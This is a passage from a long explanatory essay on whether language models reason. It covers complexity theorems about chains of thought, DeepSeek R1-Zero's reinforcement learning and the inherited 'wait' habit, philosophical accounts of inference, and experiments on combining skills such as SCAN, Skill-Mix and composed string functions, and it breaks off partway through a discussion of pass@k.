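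A model that has to answer immediately would run out of layers if it went through the swaps one at a time, but it can combine them in parallel. One round of computation combines the first and second swaps into a single rearrangement, the third and fourth into another, and so on. The next round combines those rearrangements in pairs. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list: eight swaps take three rounds, 1,000 take ten and a million take twenty. The mathematician David Barrington showed in 1986 that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no method with a fixed number of rounds works for lists of every length. With four cups, a fixed number of rounds is enough, because the rearrangements of four objects have a simpler mathematical structure.

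This theorem is about growth. A model with 60 layers has room for ten rounds even if each round takes several layers, so the theorem does not imply that it will fail on 1,000 swaps. Whether it fails depends on what it learned. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to track swapped objects and found that they consistently learned one of two parallel methods. One closely resembles the rounds described above. The other first works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then uses the rounds to narrow down the rest.

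In practice, written steps can greatly improve accuracy. Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers. With the intermediate orders written out, even networks with few layers did well. To test whether the written orders helped only by giving the network more information during training, the team also trained networks to predict the same orders without reading them back in. Those networks could not solve the task well, so the benefit came from feeding the results back.

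The cup problem is one example of a large family of tasks. According to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), the same problem is central to following a chess game from a list of moves, working out what a Python program does and keeping track of the things mentioned in a text.

### What the theorems leave to training

The theorems are about which networks could exist. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the limits apply to every trained model, but the positive results do not guarantee that training will produce a network that uses its steps well.

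Feng and colleagues tested this with small transformers and a million training examples per task. Three-layer networks trained on worked solutions were almost perfect at arithmetic, systems of equations and two standard programming problems. Networks trained to give only the answer mostly scored below 60%, even with more layers. A three-layer network trained on expressions with up to 15 operations still did well on expressions with 16 to 18, which suggests that it had learned a method that works on problems slightly longer than its examples. Because the examples had shown it the method, the experiment is evidence that a network can learn to carry out a long procedure, but it doesn't test whether the network could have invented one.

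A model can also fail to learn a procedure that its training text spells out. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) trains networks on five objects and a list of swaps. In one version of the task, the text gives the full order after each swap. Many of the tokens in this text are routine markers, and models trained in the ordinary way can have trouble picking out the few that determine the result. Performance on such tasks also varies among the best-known models. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on five documents, each describing 1,000 events in which rooms were swapped. Three models solved all five by reasoning alone, and five solved at most one.

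The theorems are more about serial steps than about language. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that run their layers in a loop before writing anything. Looping also adds serial steps, and it can match any deterministic computation that a chain of thought performs in the same number of steps. An ordinary transformer gets its extra steps by writing. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes that using text to track every small change can waste computation and use up the limited amount of text that a model can take in. Lambert asks whether critics would find machine reasoning easier to accept if it happened silently, as much human thinking does.

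None of this settles the dispute with Chollet, because carrying out a memorized procedure takes serial steps just as a new one does. A model might write down the order after every swap because it recalls that procedure from its training text. It would get the full benefit the theorems describe while only retrieving a skill. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar argument, which is also compatible with the theorems. It argues that a request for written steps constrains the model to imitate the form of solutions it saw in pretraining, and that such imitation may generalize poorly and reproduce fallacies as readily as sound arguments.

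But the theorems weaken Chollet's 2024 argument that a model with fixed weights can only look up stored programs. A computer's processor is also fixed, yet it can run programs written after it was made, because they are stored in memory. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction shows that a chain of thought can serve as memory in the same way. Fixed weights therefore do not prevent a model from writing out a new procedure and then following it.

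### Rewarding only the answer

If written steps can do this much, a model trained only to get answers right might learn to write more of them. The DeepSeek team tested this most directly with R1-Zero, which it trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. The team skipped the usual stage in which a model first imitates written solutions. It suspected that human solutions would limit the model, partly because they often leave out the checking. The team prompted the model to think before answering but didn't tell it how.

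Over 10,400 rounds of training, with 32 questions per round and 16 attempts at each, the model produced about 5.3 million answers. It finally scored 77.9% on AIME, or 86.7% when the team took the most common of several answers, well above the average human competitor. The chains of thought grew longer although no reward depended on length. After 8,200 rounds the team doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

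Besides rechecking its work, the model began to try other approaches. Partway through training, while solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x, it squared both sides twice to reach a fourth-degree equation. It then stopped, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went through the problem again from the start. DeepSeek's researchers presented this behavior as something the model developed by itself once it had the right incentives. The simplest explanation is that answers with more working and checking were correct more often, so training made them more common. If the steps did not help the model reach the answer, it would be hard to explain why rewarding only the answer made them so much longer.

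Defenders of retrieval reply that these habits were already in the training text, and the evidence largely supports them. *DeepSeek-R1* says in an appendix that the base model had seen a significant amount of written reasoning in pretraining, and that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested that base model on 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers that contained such reflections were not necessarily more accurate. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested models at different points in pretraining and found that a model given its own incorrect reasoning, followed by the word "Wait", could go on to say that it had made a mistake.

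Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. Developers had trained 18 of these models by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever wrote the word, and it stayed almost absent in 17 of them. Models usually picked it up from training text instead. Of the 14 models that learned from examples of written reasoning and whose base models lacked the word, 13 began to use it.

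This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning creates the habit from nothing. It also makes it harder to explain the models' improvement by the habit, since accuracy across the 18 models rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B went from 10.8% to 91.4% on a set of mathematics problems while writing "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Part of that gain came from a prompt format that suited the base model badly. Still, the models learned to get far more answers right without this well-known sign of machine reasoning, and similar phrases such as "hold on" did not replace it. These results don't show whether the models gained new skills or became more reliable at using old ones.

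A habit learned from training text can still be useful. People also learn from others to check their work, and this helps if it catches mistakes. Kou and colleagues gave models partial solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error, and recorded how often the next two sentences contained "wait" or a similar word. The open model OLMo-3 had picked up "wait" from its training text. Reinforcement learning made such words a better signal of real errors, though the model also became more likely to write them when nothing was wrong.

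## What counts as reasoning under different definitions

A model that checks its work because it learned the habit from its training text is reasoning by Taylor's definition, but perhaps not by Chollet's stronger one. Lambert and Chollet could agree on everything the model did and still disagree about whether it was reasoning.

Three hypothetical systems can show how much of the dispute is like this. Each receives the question about the nine-day week and answers "day 5". The first is a lookup table that lists a sensible reply to everything anyone could type. The second is a calculator programmed to add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by nine. The third is a reasoning model that writes "100 = 11 × 9 + 1, so day 5".

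Some people define reasoning by its results. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that large language models are the only AI systems with substantial success at general reasoning, since they can summarize, converse and write cogent essays on almost any topic. It adds that even a model copying its replies from its training text would have to solve a very hard inference problem to choose the right text.

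Others define reasoning by its steps. *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), a survey of research on language models, defines it as the process of drawing conclusions from available information, and separates how a system reasons from how well it scores. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as a search for intermediate ideas that connect two things the mind cannot compare directly, and traces this definition to John Locke. A model that runs a familiar two-line recipe for the nine-day week does hardly any searching. It searches more if it first tries the seven-day template, finds that it does not fit and looks for something else.

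A more demanding definition requires the thinker to grasp why the conclusion follows. Chollet's stronger sense requires a new procedure. Finally, one can define reasoning by reliability across different subject matter, so that a system reasons about cycles if it answers questions about them correctly whether they involve days, seats at a round table or made-up words.

| Reasoning means | Lookup table | Calculator | Reasoning model |
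|---|---|---|---|
| Good results on many kinds of problem | Yes | No, only arithmetic | Yes |
| Steps that follow from one another | No | Yes, if hidden operations count | Yes, if the answer depends on the steps |
| Grasping why the conclusion follows | No | No | Disputed |
| Building a new procedure | No | No | Only if training did not supply the method |
| Reliability across contents | Yes | Yes, within arithmetic | Depends on its error rate |

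Engineers know exactly how a calculator works, so two people who disagree about whether it reasons can only be disagreeing about the word. With a reasoning model, people can also disagree about whether its answer depends on its steps, what its training text contained and how often it fails. These questions would need investigation even if everyone agreed on a definition of "reasoning" or stopped using the word.

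### Grasping why the conclusion follows

In *What is inference?* (2012), the philosopher Paul Boghossian asks what makes something an inference and not just one thought following another. In his opening example, he wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, and he concludes that they are wet.

Boghossian argues that a thinker infers a conclusion only if he takes his premises to support it and draws it for that reason. He calls this the taking condition. To show that causation between thoughts is not enough, he imagines a habitually depressed man in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" always triggers the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but the man does not infer the second from the first.

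The condition would explain why some logically valid steps seem impossible as inferences. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but no ordinary person could infer it in one step, because nobody can see that the axioms support it without the proof. The condition also distinguishes a mathematician, who takes the premises to guarantee the conclusion, from a scientist, who takes them only to make it likely.

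Boghossian takes his description of reasoning from Gilbert Harman, who in 1986 called it a "reasoned change in view". A thinker starts with some beliefs and adds new ones, gives up old ones, or both. The taking condition is meant to explain what makes such a change reasoned. Harman also distinguished an argument, which is a set of premises and a conclusion, from an inference, which is something that happens in a thinker. A chain of thought can therefore contain a good argument without showing that any inference took place.

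Harman's description is easier to apply to a reasoning model. If the model writes "day 6", then "wait", and then corrects itself to day 5, something other than its weights has changed. Whether this is a change in *view* depends on whether the model has beliefs. The taking condition also requires that the model settled on day 5 because it took the remainder to support that answer. The word "so" in its text is poor evidence of this, since "so" is likely to follow a calculation anyway.

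Many philosophers reject the taking condition even for people. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, argue that children and animals seem able to reason without having the concept of a reason. Boghossian had already raised this worry, using the example of a child playing hide-and-seek who sees a friend's bicycle against a tree and works out that the friend must be hiding somewhere else.

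Another objection goes back to Lewis Carroll. Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing "if it rained, and if rain means wet streets, then the streets are wet". If this belief is another premise, the thinker must also believe that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion. That belief becomes a premise too, and so on without end. Treating the first belief as background avoids the endless list, but this leaves the problem of explaining how it leads the thinker to the conclusion without a further inference.

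Wright (2012) thought the right response was to drop the taking condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. McHugh and Way suggest that weaker conditions can explain much of what makes the stronger one attractive. For example, someone who infers a conclusion must at least not think that the premises fail to support it. One could look for violations of this weaker condition in a model's text, such as a chain of thought that dismisses a calculation as irrelevant and then relies on it. However, a calculator would trivially satisfy the condition, because it has no beliefs about whether premises support a conclusion.

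Boghossian later came to think that the regress problems can be solved. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he suggests that people recognize basic support relations by intuition, without inferring them. A general intention can then guide a person without further inference, as when a tennis player intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left.

In the same essay he excludes machines, on the grounds that nobody holds a machine responsible for reasoning badly. This would rule out a language model whatever researchers found inside it. But Boghossian says that he is stipulating the kind of inference that matters to the theory of knowledge. He allows that a looser notion, in which one representation leads to another because of their contents, may well cover what people call inference in animals and machines. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses a less intellectual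 account, in which a rule built into a system's architecture plays much of the role that Boghossian gives to taking. A philosopher who says that models cannot infer in Boghossian's sense therefore does not contradict an engineer who says that they can in this less intellectual sense.

### Block's machine and the limits of behavior

Judging reasoning by behavior alone would avoid the difficulty of pinning down the internal process. The best-known objection is a thought experiment in the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block was responding to a refinement of Alan Turing's test, which counts a machine as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. By "intelligence" he meant something like having thought or reason.

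Block imagined a team of programmers writing down every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly, then storing them all in a machine. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the person replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences and prints the fourth. The machine can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" and credited any clever pun it made to the programmer who thought of it.

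Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He did not require the process to resemble a human one, and he accepted that Martians with quite different minds could be intelligent. He acknowledged that he could say little about which processes qualify, but suggested that they might involve abstract principles of learning and problem-solving. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behavior, rather than its inner workings, shows this.

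Nobody could build the machine from ordinary materials. Block supposed that about 10¹⁵ English sentences of 20 words make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block didn't think this mattered, because he was refuting a claim about what "intelligence" means, and a logically possible counterexample is enough for that.

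A real language model is too small to be such a table. Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion weights, so storing a separate reply to each of Block's 10¹⁵ sentences would mean fitting roughly 2,500 replies into every weight, and that would cover only the opening line of a conversation. The training text could not have supplied the entries either, since even the 15.5 trillion tokens used for Kimi K2 have room for fewer than one in a thousand of those sentences. A model that replies sensibly to most of what people type must use something much more compact than a list.

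Size limits rule out pure memorization of answers, but they leave open how general a model's stored procedures are. The model could still be using Chollet's store of small programs, since one program for addition covers more sums than any list could. Parts of the model could also work like a table. Block mentioned a hybrid that combines a fairly small stock of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's early program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words.

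### The argument that a language model is a Markov kernel

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) uses the mathematics of language models to argue that they do not reason. The definitions he surveys mostly describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. He then describes a language model as a Markov process, one whose next state depends only on its present state.

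The present state here is all the text the model can take in at once. Mathematicians use the term "Markov kernel" for the rule that turns each possible text into probabilities for the next token. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a maximum length of L, the number of possible texts is about V<sup>L</sup>, which is enormous but finite.

Pretraining fits this kernel to the training text, and its objective does not require the model to treat logically equivalent questions alike. Højer says that when a model seems to follow logic, it is reproducing regularities in the data without any explicit logical mechanism. He prefers to call this "inference", which he thinks has no psychological connotations. But Boghossian uses "inference" for an act that requires a thinker to appreciate reasons, so the term is no less ambiguous than "reasoning".

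The problem with the argument is that the description fits too many systems. A calculator has a finite memory, and its next state depends on its present state and the key pressed, so it is a Markov kernel whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. The same is true of the proof checker Lean running on an ordinary computer, although Lean is one of the clearest examples of an explicit logical mechanism. If being a Markov kernel ruled out logic, Lean would not follow logic either.

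The description may even fit people. Block argued that everything reaching a person's senses could be rounded off finely enough that the person would still think and act the same. A person could then receive only a finite number of different inputs in a finite time. He also pointed out that human memory is finite. If brain states can be rounded off in the same way, a person is a system with finitely many states, each of which gives probabilities for the next. Calling such a system "memoryless" means only that whatever it remembers is part of its present state. For this reason, Lawrence and Maasch accept Markov processes as a special case of reasoning in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (2025), provided that the present state holds everything needed for the next step.

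Højer's point about training is stronger than the point about finiteness and does not depend on it. It gives a good reason to expect inconsistency, since a model can match its training text closely while treating two equivalent questions differently. However, a training objective determines which outputs score well, and a network may score well by developing a mechanism that the objective does not specify. The Llama model that adds 6 and 8 to find a month appears to have done this. Højer's description also fits pretraining better than the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which rewards correct answers whether or not they are typical of any text.

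His paper also offers a way to measure reliability across contents. One number, ε, limits how far a model's probabilities may shift when someone rewrites a question without changing its logic. Suppose the correct conclusion is "day 5", and a model gives it a probability of 0.9 and "day 6" a probability of 0.1. After someone renames the days, the model gives the corresponding answers 0.7 and 0.3. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is 0.2, so ε is at least 0.2. Another number, δ, measures how far the probability of the correct conclusion falls short of 1. Here δ is at least 0.3, because it also covers the reworded question.

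These numbers are useful, and they allow comparison by degree, whereas the other definitions give only a yes or a no. But Block's table, if extended to answer every question correctly, would score zero, the best possible score, on both measures. Højer accepts that such measurements show only how stable the model is.

### Explanations without checking

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a likely cause. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may reasonably conclude that it rained, but can't be certain, because a sprinkler would also explain the water.

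In the team's illustrative dialogue, a user says that Alice found Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilled cup of coffee. The model's reply gives two possible explanations, that Bob slipped on the coffee or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and calls slipping plausible. The team argues that the model has a "stochastic core" and only appears to perform abduction, which means weighing possible explanations for what is observed. It draws likely words from a probability distribution, and the result resembles an explanation because people filled the training text with explanations. On this view, the model predicts the word "fire" without inferring a real fire the way a person who sees smoke does.

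Randomness cannot disqualify the model from reasoning. Floridi and colleagues themselves note that whether a process is random depends on how it is described. A man who wears a suit whenever his morning coin toss comes up heads seems unpredictable to his coworkers, but not to anyone who saw the coin. Also, a model that always picks the most probable token involves no chance when it answers.

The more important part of their argument is that the model proposes explanations without testing them against the world. This is a serious limitation in Bob's case, because the model can't find out from the conversation whether he fainted. It matters much less for the nine-day week, where a model can check its answer by counting forward on the page. The argument is therefore weaker when applied to mathematics than to empirical investigation.

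Floridi and colleagues also grant that models can recombine known pieces in novel ways. They say this may look like rudimentary reasoning but is better described as statistical inference. If a model used the same ability to build a program for a new task, Chollet would count it as reasoning in his stronger sense. The two sides seem to accept the same fact but disagree about what to call it.

### Defining the word before measuring

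In *What is AI reasoning?*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, Lawrence and Maasch argue that researchers should say what they mean by reasoning before they claim to have measured it. They call for operational definitions, which tie an abstract idea to something observable. For example, a psychologist might define anxiety as a score on a particular test.

The two researchers themselves define reasoning as repeatedly applying rules to beliefs and evidence. In the nine-day week example, the starting belief is "day 4", the evidence is that 100 days pass, and applying the rule gives the new belief, "day 5". People may write the rules or the system may learn them from data, but the system must apply them exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". They call a system that produces reasoning-like text without such a process a "reasoning zombie".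 They do not try to settle whether today's reasoning models are zombies.

A calculator reasons by this standard. Llama-3.1-8B does not meet it for the weekday rule, because it gets only 92% of simple weekday questions right. A person who sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes would not meet it either, though Lawrence and Maasch make no claims about people. They also distinguish applying a rule from choosing it. A process can be valid even if the system picks its rules at random, and they attribute creativity and intelligence to the choice of rules. Chollet's stronger sense of reasoning is mostly about that choice. The two definitions therefore disagree about a calculator, which meets only Lawrence and Maasch's, and about an inventive but careless mathematician, who would meet only Chollet's.

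The definition is also very permissive unless someone names the rules beforehand. Block's machine exactly follows the rule "find the matching conversation and print its next line", and a language model exactly follows the rule for turning its weights and a text into probabilities. Lawrence and Maasch acknowledge that their definition is broad, and they leave researchers to map it onto each problem. In practice, a researcher has to state the rule, such as "divide by the length of the cycle and keep the remainder", and then show that the model applies it.

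### Whether the word matters

Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, thinks the name is secondary. He told Quanta Magazine that people need a system that carries out an algorithm dependably, "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not." A 2025 blog post, *Debating If LLM Reasoning Is "Actually Reasoning" Is Meaningless*, says more bluntly that a reasoning model is simply one that generates more tokens before its final answer and performs better as a result, and that nobody promised anything more.

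For most practical purposes Linzen is right. Someone who uses a model to schedule shifts on a nine-day rota needs to know how often it gets the day wrong, and deciding whether to call what it does "reasoning" wouldn't help them find out. But the internal process still matters by his standard, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible questions, and what they should expect on the rest depends on how the model got the tested ones right. Success with cycles of nine and eleven days is good evidence about cycles of thirteen if the model uses the remainder method, but not if it has a separate template for each length. Testers can't stipulate that a real model never fails, as Block could with his machine.

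Another problem with the blog post's definition is that readers do not take "reasoning model" to mean "model that writes more tokens". The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about such names in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), and he thought the programmer was the person most likely to be misled. In a passage that Quanta Magazine reprints, he complained that programmers who call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" assume what they ought to show. He advised them to call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

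"Reasoning model", "chain of thought" and "thinking tokens" are the kind of names McDermott criticized. Under his rule, a developer would have to describe the model as one trained to write long texts before answering, and then give evidence that the texts do some part of what reasoning does. The rule applies equally to critics, because "retrieval" also names an ability. Calling a model's main loop "RETRIEVE" does not show that the training data ever contained the answer or the procedure behind it.

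## Whether models combine learned skills into new ones

To show that a model does more than retrieve skills, a tester has to know that it has two skills and then see it combine them in a way that did not appear in its training. Researchers tried this with much smaller networks long before today's language models existed.

### Systematicity and the SCAN test

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that people who have one cognitive ability also have closely related ones. For example, any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity, and attributed it to people thinking in symbols that keep their meaning wherever they appear and combining them by rules. A neural network learns associations instead, so they thought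 it might handle one of the two sentences and fail on the other. They argued that a network could be reliably systematic only if it implemented a system of symbols and rules. Marcus makes a similar argument about language models today.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested this argument with SCAN, a made-up language of 13 words in which each of 20,910 commands translates into one sequence of actions. "Jump around right", for example, means turning right and jumping, four times over. They trained small networks from scratch on some of the commands and tested them on others.

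After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. A network trained on only 4% of the commands still reached about 93%. The networks did much worse when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. After training on every command that takes up to 22 actions, the best network got only 20.8% of the longer ones right. In another version, the training data included many commands with "walk" and "run" but used "jump" only on its own. The networks then failed on commands like "jump twice", which a person who had just learned the verb could follow at once.

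Lake and Baroni concluded that their networks could recombine familiar pieces but had not learned the rules. Other researchers disputed how much this proved. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization, and describes the evidence gathered since Fodor and Pylyshyn as inconclusive. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that the networks had memorized real regularities in the training set. A network might learn, for example, that "jump" never appears next to "twice", which is true of its data. A network with a different design did substantially better.

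According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks, which process neighboring words together, also improved on the original results. Their errors followed no pattern, though, which suggested that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. So systematicity depended partly on design and training data, and a network could be partly systematic. All these networks were trained only on SCAN, whereas a language model is trained on thousands of verbs in many combinations and might have learned a general way of handling new ones.

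### Familiar fragments of longer calculations

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) looked for such general methods in OpenAI's models. They tested the models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two that are next to each other in the list. Each problem breaks down into small steps that depend on one another. To multiply 49 by 7, one multiplies 9 by 7 to get 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6, then multiplies 4 by 7 and adds the 6 to get 34. The answer is 343.

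GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. To find out whether practice would help, researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practiced but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. The researchers also kept training it long after its accuracy had stopped rising, in case it learned a general method late. One of these runs, which cost $50,000, made no difference.

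The models' wrong answers were often partly right because the models had learned shortcuts for the first and last digits. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get the 3 in 343 from 9 × 7 alone. The first digit is fairly easy to guess from the first digits of the numbers. Dziri and colleagues also checked how often the partial calculations in a problem had appeared in training, and attributed the models' successes partly to that exposure. They concluded that transformers match fragments of calculations they have seen and do not necessarily develop a systematic method.

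The evidence about fragments is ambiguous, because a model that recombines its skills also uses familiar pieces. Anyone who multiplies two new numbers by the school method reuses products from the multiplication table. The failure on larger problems is stronger evidence, but a model could fail either because it lacks the general method or because it has the method and makes too many slips. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. Dziri and colleagues accept that errors accumulate in this way and treat it as a further limit on transformers. But the dispute about retrieval requires distinguishing an unreliable general method from a store of fragments.

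### Skill-Mix and the number of possible combinations

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) used a counting argument to show that a model can combine skills in ways that were missing from its training text. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five skills from 100. Pairing each combination with one of 100 topics gives about 7.5 billion writing assignments, from which a tester can pick one at random.

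Their list contained 101 skills of language and everyday thinking, such as metaphor and the red herring. Each had an entry or listing in Wikipedia, so it had almost certainly appeared in every model's training data. In one example, GPT-4 was asked to write three sentences about dueling that showed self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism (an inference from what is true of most members of a group) and common knowledge of physics. Its duelist called victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground" and blamed any possible defeat on uneven terrain. GPT-4 wrote four sentences instead of three, but corrected the mistake when told to check its work. The researchers tried some four-skill assignments themselves and needed more than seven minutes for each.

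GPT-4 also graded the texts, and the team checked samples. A text earned full marks if it showed every skill, stayed on topic, made sense and kept to the length limit. The table gives the share of assignments for which at least one of three attempts earned full marks.

| Skills to combine | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, strictest version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
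| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |

The strictest version leaves out 17 skills that are common in ordinary text and gives no credit for any skill the model mentions by name.

The number of combinations does not by itself show that GPT-4 was doing anything new, because trillions of tokens have room for billions of short passages. The argument also depends on how rare the skills are. For the strictest version, Yu and colleagues estimated from a large open collection of text that a skill appears on average in at most 1.44% of sentences and a topic in at most 0.22%. They put the size of the collection at no more than 50 billion sentences. If the skills occur independently, the expected number of passages that show five given skills on a given topic is at most

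0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07

The training text would then cover at most about 7% of the assignments. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so over a third of its successes were new combinations even if it succeeded on every assignment the text covered. With six skills, the expected number falls to about 0.001, so nearly all of GPT-4's successes, on 8% of assignments, must have been new combinations.

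The estimate is rough. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so the team used another collection. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since writers who use one rhetorical device may be more likely to use others, and the team could check it only for pairs of skills. GPT-4 also graded its own work, although its grades differed from the average of five human experts by less than the experts differed from one another. Even so, the gap between 0.1% and 8% is wide enough to allow for large errors.

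It is less clear what kind of combining this is. A text can contain a metaphor and a syllogism without either depending on the other. The length limit makes it harder to keep the skills separate, because a model that must show five skills in four sentences has to show at least two in the same sentence. But even then, no skill uses another's output as its input, as the steps of a calculation do.

Models can also improve at these assignments with training. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) trained models on texts that combined up to three skills, then tested them on combinations of up to five, including skills absent from the training texts. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as showing that small models can learn to combine skills in a way that generalizes.

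### Two functions and their composition

Most experiments leave doubt about which skills a model already had. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, removed much of that doubt by using made-up skills. The researchers wrote 25 small functions that change a string of characters, for example by sorting the letters, removing the vowels or adding the reversed string to the end. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16, so a model could not guess from the name what a function does.

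Two of them can serve as an example. The function func_16 removes a character if it repeats the one before it, and func_15 puts each character in brackets. To work out func_15(func_16("book")), one starts with the inner function:

- func_16 turns "book" into "bok".
- func_15 turns "bok" into "«b»«o»«k»".

Applying the functions in the other order gives a different answer. First, func_15 turns "book" into "«b»«o»«o»«k»". Then func_16 leaves that string unchanged, because brackets now separate the two o's and no two neighboring characters are the same. A model that knows each function perfectly can therefore still fail if it stops after one function or applies them in the wrong order.

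The team first taught the single functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. It showed the model a function's definition and a string, collected several written solutions to each problem and kept the correct ones. It then deleted the definitions from the prompts and trained the model to produce the same solutions without them, so the model had to store what each function does in its weights. This stage covered all 25 functions and about 116,000 solutions, none of which combined two functions.

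In the second stage, the team divided the functions into two groups. The model practiced on pairs from one group, without seeing any definitions, and the test used only functions from the other. The model had therefore learned every function in the test but had never practiced combining them.

The team trained one model with reinforcement learning and another by imitation. The imitation model also tried the problems, but the team then trained it to reproduce its own correct solutions token by token, and repeated this cycle several times. A third model received reinforcement learning on single functions only.

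| Practice in the second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Imitation on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of nested functions also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to about 15%, with smaller gains on five, although the model had never practiced on more than two. More practice on single functions raised accuracy on those functions to about 90% but did almost nothing for longer chains, so the model's difficulty with longer chains did not come from knowing the individual functions poorly.

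The models' errors support the same conclusion. On problems with three functions, each of the less successful models ignored part of the composition in more than half its responses and misread how the functions fitted together in over a third. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model never ignored the composition, and its most common mistake was getting one of the functions wrong.

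The most surprising result came from a different task, Countdown, in which a player combines a few numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For instance, 95, 14 and 18 can make 99, as 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had been taught the basic skills of Countdown along with the string functions solved about 17% of the puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on the string functions alone, partly on pairs of them, it solved 35%. The same reinforcement learning did not help a model that had not learned the basic skills of Countdown. With four numbers, the improved model solved only about 6% of the puzzles.

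This is good evidence that a model can carry out combinations it never practiced. It is less certain that reinforcement learning created the ability. A model such as Llama was pretrained on a great deal of computer code, where one function inside another is extremely common. The first stage then trained it on 116,000 solutions that each used one function, which may have taught it to stop after one. Training on pairs could have restored a general method of combining functions that the model had learned in pretraining, even though the functions themselves were new. The team also acknowledges that artificial functions may not capture reasoning in realistic subjects, where skills have less clear boundaries.

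### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it mostly does not. They compared base models with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning, and gave both many tries at each problem.

Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its tries, then

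pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost always fail on a single try. But the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%, so its pass@256 is about 99.4%. Allowing many tries therefore changes what is measured, from how reliably a model solves problems to which problems it can solve at all.

The two can conflict. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 90% on problem A but lowers it to zero on problem B.

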